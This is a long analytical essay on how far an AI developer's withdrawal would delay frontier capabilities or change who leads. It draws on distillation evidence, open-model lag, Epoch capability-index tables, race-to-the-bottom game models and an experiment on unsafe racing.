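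It is harder to tell how much such copying helps. Epoch AI thinks it could reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but says the evidence is patchy. Copying probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing without closing it. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a model builder at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' answers, says that these answers are mostly useful as a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check and learns from its successes. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged the effect of the campaigns against Claude "very mixed", but thought copying could still help a developer catch up much more quickly.

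If Anthropic closed, these developers would lose Claude as a source but could turn to other models. Epoch AI describes an analysis of characteristic words and phrases suggesting that DeepSeek's models switched from resembling OpenAI's to resembling Google's, though it was unsure how much weight to give the analysis. If the switch was real, distillers can replace one model with another fairly easily, and losing Claude would slow them only where it was clearly better than everything else on sale.

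Anthropic's case for continuing rests partly on the claim that rivals would carry on without it. Anthropic also says that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If that is true of Claude in particular, closing Anthropic would slow some of those rivals. Both claims can hold if Chinese developers can copy OpenAI and Google instead, or if the rivals Anthropic has in mind are American companies that do their own research. A developer that makes both claims ought to say which of these explanations it relies on.

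#### Released weights

If a developer publishes its model's weights, rivals can keep using the model even if the developer closes, whereas they would lose access to Claude if Anthropic closed. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, did the first stage of training for its model Inkling independently, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage, in which a model learns from example answers. It also cites a count in which Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

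#### How much copying can save

Copying has limits even when the method is public. A company that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of release would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the rival would keep improving its models in the meantime. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed the need for their own research. It also cites a study of other industries that found a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when firms with similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. This measures value to investors, so it cannot be used for k, but it suggests that knowledge from rivals usefully supplements a company's own research and is a poor substitute for it.

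If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would be more likely to speed up, because they do a great deal of their own research and could buy most of the freed chips. Chinese developers would be more likely to slow down, because they rely more on copying others' ideas and have less access to the chips.

### What the open-model lag can show

The lag between closed and open models is the most common measure of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months from 2023 to late 2025, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

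Other methods give longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index, 2023 to late 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking and computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
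| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |

*How far behind are open models* uses about 110 comparisons from 17 tests. For each test, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. The longer lag on private tests may mean that developers of open models train on material close to the public questions. It may also be partly due to testers often running open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. The last two figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

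A lag can be short at one level of ability even if the best closed model is far ahead. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, runs from about 148 to 159, wider than the 8-point average gap.

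The lag measures how far followers trail leaders who are still working, not how fast followers would progress if the leaders stopped. Suppose an open model matches a closed one after four months. Its developer may have copied the closed model, or may have been on the way to the same result with fewer chips. The closed developer's withdrawal would slow the follower only in the first case. Epoch AI attributes the fairly steady gap between Chinese and American models to a fairly steady gap in computing power, an explanation that doesn't involve copying.

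Comparing what followers did before and after a particular disclosure would give better evidence. MiniMax's change of direction within 24 hours is evidence of this kind, but it shows only that MiniMax tried to copy, not how much it gained. The timing of the responses to o1 is also suggestive, but it is weaker evidence because nobody outside the companies knows what they had already started.

The open-model lag is also a poor guide to the gaps between the leading developers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out within a month of each other in early 2026, and Epoch AI scored them at 155.3, 156.6 and 156.1. If one of these companies had stopped, the others would have been much less than four months behind, which matters for estimating how long a withdrawal delays a capability.

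### How one company's success changes others' spending

A successful product also changes what rivals spend money on, even if they learn nothing technical from it. CNA reported in May 2026 that the popularity of Claude Code had led OpenAI to focus on coding and scale back efforts such as its video generator, Sora. After DeepSeek released R1 as an open model in January 2025, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a motive. In 2026, by contrast, demand from Anthropic and Google made renting out chips more attractive to SpaceX than some of its own AI projects.

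*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* calls a general version of this pressure the Red Queen effect. Customers compare the models on sale, so one developer's improvement reduces the value of everyone else's models, and the others must invest just to keep their position. On this reasoning, if a strong competitor withdrew, the rest could slow down a little.

Competitive pressure might also increase when a developer leaves, because its rivals would compete for its customers, and the revenue from them would fund more research. The developer's past success can also keep encouraging rivals after it is gone. OpenAI would probably have spent less on coding in 2026 if Claude Code had never existed, because it would have had less evidence of demand. If Anthropic closed now, OpenAI would already know how large that market is and would have more reason to pursue it.

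### Safety methods

Methods for making models safer spread through the same channels, but less reliably. A company can read a rival's safety research, hire its safety staff or adopt its tests. Anthropic said in its account of the distillation campaigns that it was sharing technical signs of such attacks with other AI developers and cloud companies. If Anthropic closed, that help would stop, though safety researchers who moved to OpenAI or Google would take their experience with them.

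Training a model on a rival's answers transfers safety methods badly, and Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. A developer doing this can choose which questions to ask, and will mostly ask those that teach coding or reasoning. Some protections, such as filters that check requests before they reach the model, don't appear in the answers. Users can also strip safeguards from published weights after downloading them.

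A rival will adopt a better training method because it improves the product, but it may adopt a safety method only if customers or regulators care. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would therefore probably lose more in safety than in general capability, provided Anthropic's safety research is as distinctive as the company believes. Outsiders could check part of this by finding out which of Anthropic's published safety methods OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers use.

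## Measuring replacement in months of delay

If a developer closes, its rivals may eventually build everything it would have built, only later. To measure how much later, pick a level of capability, c, and compare two dates:

displaced capability months at c = (date when anyone reaches c without the developer) − (date when anyone reaches c with it).

If a developer's closure pushes a capability's arrival from March to August, the delay is five months. The delay is zero if a rival would have reached the capability first anyway, and negative if the closure speeds rivals up enough. It can also differ a lot between capability levels, so a developer who claims that others would replace it should say which capability it means.

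The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that someone who makes a discovery gives the world the use of it for the period before somebody else would have made it. A mathematician who proves a theorem a year before a colleague would have gives mathematics one year's use of it, which may be worth much less than the theorem itself. Bostrom allows that even a short head start can be valuable if people use the discovery at once or build on it.

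The same reasoning applies to harm, although the value of a month's delay depends on what people do with it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If models had acquired that skill three months later, browser makers would have had three more months to speed up their updates, but the delay would have achieved little unless they used the extra time.

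### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To count months, we need a scale that shows when one model has matched another. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one, even for models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability and each test has a difficulty, and Epoch AI estimates them all together from the available scores. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score on a test is

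1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is a slope that measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 would score 27%, a model at 150 would score 50%, and a model at 155 would score 73%. Epoch AI can place a new model that took only the hard tests because other models took both the hard tests and the easier ones.

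Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In July 2026 the index used more than 50 tests and covered 168 models released since the start of 2023. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as it adds models and tests, so old scores can change slightly between editions.

### Taking one developer out of the record

The simplest estimate of the delay is the number of days between the release of a model that set a record on the index and the release of another company's model that scored at least as high. The table uses release dates and scores from a recent edition by Epoch AI, except for GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, which Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

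| Developer removed | Its model | Release | First rival model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | o1-preview | 84 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, already on sale | 0 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | At most 86 days |
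| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | o3 | 16 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |

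The Fable 5 figure is an upper limit because another rival may have passed it in August. Opus 4.6 is in the table because it set a record in the July edition. Its delay was zero then too, since OpenAI released the slightly stronger GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day.

The rows cover only the levels each developer reached first, which makes developers look harder to replace than they usually are. The highest score rose by about 36 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and Anthropic was first to reach only about 2.3 of them. Averaged over all 36 points, removing Anthropic delays the frontier by less than five days and removing Google delays it by less than three. Removing OpenAI delays it by about 52 days, even without counting GPT-4's lead.

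#### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top score between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, more than three times as long as the next-longest leader, OpenAI's o1, which led for 98 days.

Seven weeks is too short an estimate of the typical delay after losing a leading company, because companies often break their own records. GPT-5 lost the record after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, but rivals took 103 days to match GPT-5. On the newer scores, the record passed from one company to another only nine times up to the release of Fable 5, and companies that took it kept it for a median of roughly 12 weeks.

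#### How small differences change the count

Tiny differences in score can change these delays by months. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06. Grok 4, which xAI released 84 days later, scored 146.91, so it doesn't count as a match and the delay is 216 days. In the July edition, both models scored 147.10, which would make the delay 84 days. The 90% interval for each score is about three points wide, so the scores can't be used to tell which model was better.

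Fable 5's delay is just as fragile. In July it scored 161.0, behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so removing Anthropic would not have delayed that level. In the newer edition, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7, and the delay is up to 86 days. Epoch AI warns that it counts a model as the new leader after any increase in score, and that several leads would last moderately longer if it required a statistically significant increase.

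### Dividing a lead by the trend

Dividing the developer's lead in points by the rate at which the highest score rises gives another estimate of the delay. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, while slightly older estimates are 15. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points. At 15 points a year, the highest score rises that much in 19 days, so the delay is under three weeks, compared with up to 86 days when we measure it by release dates.

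The gap comes mostly from the timing of launches. Companies release models every few months, and a rival that has nearly caught up in training still has to wait for its next launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Fable 5, but it scored 1.4 points lower, so the count continued until GPT-6 Astra, which passed Fable 5 by about three points. Counting release dates adds the wait for a launch to the time that rivals need to catch up. Dividing by the trend leaves out that wait, but it treats rivals as improving a little every day, at a pace that the departed developer helped to set.

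Whether to measure delay by launches or by the trend depends on the harm. Fraud by ordinary users requires a model they can access, so the wait for a launch is part of the real delay. For dangers from models that developers use internally, the trend may be more relevant.

The two methods can also disagree because a leader's new model often competes with a rival's old one at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is eight points above GPT-6 Astra, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, so it must have been developing that model long before Fable 5.2 appeared. The delay was eight days if GPT-6.2 Astra reached 174, but if it fell just short, the delay was still running at the end of the month.

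For open models, Epoch AI measured an 8-point gap as a four-month delay, but gaining 8 points at the trend rate would take nearly seven months. This may be partly because the highest score rose unusually fast at the start of 2026. It gained 6.6 points between 11 December and 23 April, a rate of about 18 points a year, so each point corresponded to less time.

The choice of trend matters even more over longer periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 1.2 points, which is 31 days of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that models without the newer "reasoning" training gained only 6 points a year. At that rate, the same lead is 73 days, close to the 84 days in the table.

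Dividing points by time also has a deeper problem, because equal gains in points may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as the step from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the statistical model. Counting release dates avoids this problem because it needs only the order of the scores.

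### What release dates leave out

#### When the capability existed

A model can exist for months before its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Counting from the announcement instead of the release lengthens the delay without OpenAI from 216 days to 333, although the announced version may have differed from the released one.

Rivals also hold finished models back, so only the difference matters:

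true delay = delay between releases + (time the leader held its model − time the rival held its model).

Suppose the leader tests its model for four months, the rival tests for one, and the rival releases two months after the leader. The capability then exists five months earlier than it would have without the leader. Comparing release dates therefore makes a developer that tests longer than its rivals seem easier to replace than it is. The developer's own staff may benefit from the model during testing. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before their release, had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

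#### Models that nobody outside can test

Like the public rankings, the index mostly leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI's July table lists an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview without a score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes METR's assessment of a later model that Anthropic was using internally, which was not the model behind Mythos 5.2.

Outsiders might learn more from tests of models at an earlier stage. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and suggested using it to track and pace progress. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be a useful assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If several developers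 reported this figure for the same texts, along with the dates when they finished training, outsiders could compare them without waiting for a launch. But the measure would miss improvements from later training, including the reasoning training that drove much of the recent progress.

#### Uneven skills

A single index can make one model look like a replacement for another even when the first lacks some of the second's skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out, so removing Anthropic would have delayed an overall score of 164 by two days. But Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering and Astra scored 164, so OpenAI had not yet replaced Fable 5.1 in that area. On mathematics, Astra set a record of 170.

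Epoch AI produces these field-specific scores by keeping each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating a model's capability using only the tests in that field (*Domain-specific ECI*). Its cybersecurity index also includes tests that are not in the general one. For concerns about hacking, the cybersecurity index is the better one for counting months of delay, since the general index may give a very different answer.

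High test scores may not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of the index. A rival could therefore match the leader's score well before or after it matched the leader's practical usefulness.

#### Rivals' dates would have moved too

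The table removes a developer's models but keeps every other company's release dates the same. In reality, some rivals would speed up because they could use the developer's chips, and others would slow down without its ideas.

The size of this error depends on the kind of withdrawal. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4 private, Claude 3 Opus would be a reasonable choice for the first model to match it. If OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic might not have existed either, because much of its early staff came from OpenAI. In that case, the first model to pass GPT-4 would be Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and the delay would be 427 days. This assumes that Google would have worked just as hard without OpenAI as a competitor. Similarly, the 130 days for o1-mini assume that DeepSeek would have built R1 as quickly without OpenAI's example.

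The error grows when several developers stop together. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Seven months is a starting estimate for the delay if all the American companies stopped, though it is probably too low because Chinese developers have learned a lot from American models. Even so, it is far longer than the 52-day average for removing OpenAI alone.

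### A one-time delay or a lasting change in speed

The delays in the table are one-time shifts, so rivals reach each level a fixed time later but progress at the same speed. A withdrawal may also change their speed, which would make the delay grow or shrink with each later level.

Suppose the leader would have reached a certain level T months from now, and its nearest rival is L months behind at the same speed. If the leader closes and the rival's speed changes by a fraction s, the delay is

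(T + L) / (1 + s) − T.

The table uses an invented lag of two months.

| Months until the leader would have reached the level | Rival's speed unchanged | Rival 5% faster | Rival 5% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 months | 1.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 12 | 2.0 months | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 40 | 2.0 months | 0 months | 4.2 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months | −1.0 month | 5.3 months |

If the rival speeds up, the delay disappears when T = L/s, which is 40 months here. The closure makes capabilities further away than that arrive sooner. A small change in the rival's speed hardly affects the delay for a capability a few months away, but for one five years away it can determine whether there is a delay at all. A developer's estimate based on its rivals' recent lag is therefore more reliable for its next model than for the distant systems that worry people most.

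Delaying a faster method also delays later progress by a fixed amount. Reasoning models raised the pace of the frontier from about 6 points a year to 14. If they had arrived N months later, the field would have gained 6 points a year instead of 14 during those months, and every later level would have arrived 8/14 · N months late. If the delay equaled DeepSeek-R1's 130-day lag, later levels would have arrived about 74 days late. This holds only if somebody else would have found the method 130 days later and the new pace would have been the same.

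### Estimates by judgement

Some people have estimated these delays from experience, mostly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended his work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and critics feared that it had made AI more profitable and sped up the arrival of dangerous systems.

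Christiano guessed that his involvement in RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, though they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka argued in the comments that the effect was much larger. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he thought its effect was like adding about $10 billion to AI research. Christiano objected that much of this money would have come anyway. He preferred to ask how much spending came earlier, and by how long, an approach close to Bostrom's argument.

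They then narrowed the gap. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which another commenter thought too high. Against that total, $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano thought might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed progress by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI and because he gave some weight to a much more intense race.

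Christiano and Habryka disagreed most about whether others would have done the same work. Christiano thought other OpenAI researchers would have developed RLHF or something as good, and that people would have noticed what language models could do by the time GPT-4 came out. Habryka replied that the only other company that had built an RLHF system by then was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public. He believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

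GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which gives a rough check on these estimates. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by at most 15 weeks. The effect on research should be smaller, since the main companies were already working on stronger models. This makes Christiano's range more plausible than the top of Habryka's, unless ChatGPT caused a race that GPT-4 alone would not have.

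These estimates and the table measure different things. Withholding one product is a much smaller change than removing OpenAI, and Christiano's weeks refer to the arrival of human-level AI, whereas the 352 days refer to matching GPT-4. So both could be right. A delay of nearly a year at one capability level can shrink to a few weeks at a later one if rivals are catching up.

Mowshowitz reports the main recent estimate, made by METR in November 2026, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. If Anthropic's overall progress had sped up by 1.9 times while its rivals' had not, it would make 11.4 months of progress in six months, and closing at the end of that period would displace 5.4 months more than closing at the start. But rivals use AI in their research too, so only the difference in speed would widen the gap. METR's figure also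 covers research inside only one company, and isn't a direct estimate of how much that company speeds up the whole field.

### Whether later progress makes up the time

Christiano also argued that slowing AI now might mean faster progress later. If companies spend less on training for a few years, they can later scale up faster from a lower starting point, because the money and better chips are still available. AI safety researchers call this unused capacity an *overhang*. Without RLHF, people might also have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

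Suppose the whole industry pauses for six months and then progresses 50% faster than before until it catches up with its old path. A capability that was due three months after the pause began arrives five months late, and one that was due after nine months arrives three months late. Capabilities that were due after 18 months or more arrive on time.

How much of the lost time the industry can make up after a pause depends on what accumulates during it. Money can accumulate, and chipmakers can keep producing chips, although they may build fewer if customers stop ordering. Researchers cannot save up the hours they did not work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The industry is therefore more likely to catch up if companies keep doing research and buying chips and postpone only large training runs.

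The objection is weaker when only one developer stops, because its rivals keep using their money and chips, so little unused capacity builds up across the industry. The developer that paused can catch up with its earlier plans, as Anthropic might after postponing training for six weeks, but its rivals have no delay to make up.

Christiano also thought the timing of a delay mattered. He expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work on systems close to being dangerous, because only then could they study realistic failures. An early pause followed by faster development might leave them less time with those systems. He wrote this in January 2023, before GPT-4 was released. By his reasoning, a month of delay is more useful now than it was then if today's models are close enough to the dangerous ones to show the same failures, and if companies do not rush through the months that follow.

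## Measuring replacement by who leads

Two companies can reach the same capability in the same month but handle it differently, for example by testing it for different lengths of time before release. Counting months of delay misses this difference. We can capture it by estimating the *change of leader*, which is how much a withdrawal changes each developer's chance of reaching a given capability first. We can then weight each change by how that developer would behave in the lead.

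Write p_i for developer i's chance of being first if nobody withdraws, and q_i for its chance after the withdrawal. Write h_i for the harm to expect if developer i leads, such as the probability of a disaster, and h′_i for the same harm after the withdrawal, since rivals may behave differently in a changed race. Then

change in expected harm = Σ (q_i − p_i) · h_i + Σ q_i · (h′_i − h_i).

The left sum is the effect of a different company leading, and the right sum is the effect of the remaining companies becoming more or less careful.

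In this invented example, developer A closes and its two rivals each pick up half of its chances.

| Developer | Chance of being first | Chance if A closes | Chance of disaster if it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 35% | 55% | 12% |
| C | 25% | 45% | 20% |

A's closure raises the overall chance of disaster from 13.2% to 15.6%, because the rivals that gain its chance of leading have an average disaster risk of 16%, compared with A's 10%. If A's true risk were above 16%, its closure would lower the overall chance. If C closed instead and the others split its chance of leading equally, the overall chance would fall to about 11%.

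That holds only if B and C behave as before. If they took more care in a less crowded race, and their figures fell to 10% and 17%, the overall chance would be about 13%, the same as with A open.

Measuring replacement by who leads is useful only if some developers run more risk than others. Those differences have to survive competition, because a careful company that drops its precautions when a rival catches up is no safer in the lead. The leader also needs enough of a lead to spend time on safety, and customers and governments that let it keep its own rules.

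### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how competition leads AI developers to take fewer safety precautions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

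Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

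If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team picks the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s · e more than losing to a rival, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε · s · e/μ. The cut also lowers the expected payoff by ε/n, because it adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en).

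When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risk.

If every team knows everything, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, which gives it a payoff slightly below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the second team only if e · s is greater than Δ, so the leader's safety can be at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

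The table applies the formulas to invented values, with enmity at 0.5.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The chance of disaster is much lower when skill matters more. Extra teams usually raise it, but they lower it in the middle row when μ is 5, because only weak teams take risks there and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams. The chance of disaster is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is worse than knowing only one's own when skill matters a lot, but can be better when skill matters little and enmity is low.

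Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. Their result on information gives some reason to doubt proposals that developers publish more about their progress. But their model leaves out regulators and the public, who could use that information to slow the race.

#### What happens when a team leaves

The model can also show the effect of a withdrawal. Suppose everyone knows that three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

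| Team that withdraws | Lead of the new front-runner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| The second | 0.7 | 30% |
| The third | 0.4 | 60% |

The second team's withdrawal helps most, because it widens the leader's lead. The leader's withdrawal makes things worse here, but with three or more teams it makes no difference on average, because the average gap between second and third equals the one between first and second.

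These results come entirely from the gaps between teams. Every team in the model has the same values and would behave the same way in the same position, so replacing one leader with another matters only if the new one has a wider or narrower lead. A developer's claim to be the safer leader therefore falls outside the model. Anthropic's policy is partly consistent with the model, however, because the company promises to delay a highly capable AI model while it has a significant lead.

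### Who bears the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Later models change that assumption, which greatly affects the result.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who move faster and save money by skipping safety, but who alone bear the risk of a setback. That fits a company whose faulty product leads to lawsuits or lost customers. Such a company has a selfish reason to be careful even if its rivals are not.

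The opposite case is a catastrophe that harms everyone. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early however large the catastrophe is. A simple example suggests why. Suppose a company is sure that its rival will deploy a system with a 10% chance of a disaster in which each of them would lose D. If the company waits, its expected loss is 0.1 · D. If it deploys an equally risky system first, its expected loss is the same, but it wins the prize. The size of D therefore doesn't affect its decision.

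The risk of disaster deters a company from going ahead if waiting would make the disaster less likely, for instance because its rival would then wait too. Believing that others would carry on regardless therefore helps remove the deterrent. A company that wrongly assumes its rivals would fully replace its work may help create the race it says it cannot stop.

### An experiment on falling behind

There are many theoretical models of AI races but little evidence of how people behave in one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played rival technology companies.

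In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

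The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Both of their preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe 56% of the time whether they faced a 90% or a 60% maximum, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

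The result in the title comes from analyses the researchers did not plan in advance. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just played it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The effect of falling behind was weaker. It was significant at the 5% level in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and it applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients from the version with the significant result gives an estimate for the other cases too:

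| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | −16% |
| Both Unsafe | −19% |

By these estimates, people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to play it again if they were behind, so the title is too strong. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that people match a rival's risky choices, but weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that even the matching result may not be causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

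#### Does it apply to companies?

The prize gave players a strong incentive to take risks. If both players always chose Safe in a nine-round game, each would earn about 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player would face only a 10% chance of a setback and could expect about 99 points. Leading AI developers do not currently face so large a reward for getting ahead, since several have grown at once and customers often use more than one. The experiment is more like a race to a single decisive capability than like today's market.

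The players in the experiment were individuals competing for a few pounds, and 44% of them came from South Africa. They risked only their own earnings, whereas a developer's mistakes can harm other people. Companies also have boards, regulators, reputations and staff who can resign, and they usually cannot see whether a rival has cut corners. All the groups were in a race, so the experiment can't show how often people would have played Unsafe without a rival.

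The matching result is still relevant when a developer withdraws. If a careful developer closes, rivals that copy what they see lose a careful example as well as a competitor. If it stays but cuts its precautions to keep up, it sets them a worse example.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows that a written commitment may reveal little about what a company will do. In February it dropped the pledge to pause in its 2023 policy, and in November it paused anyway. Forecasts based on the policy in force before each decision would have been too optimistic about February and too pessimistic about November.

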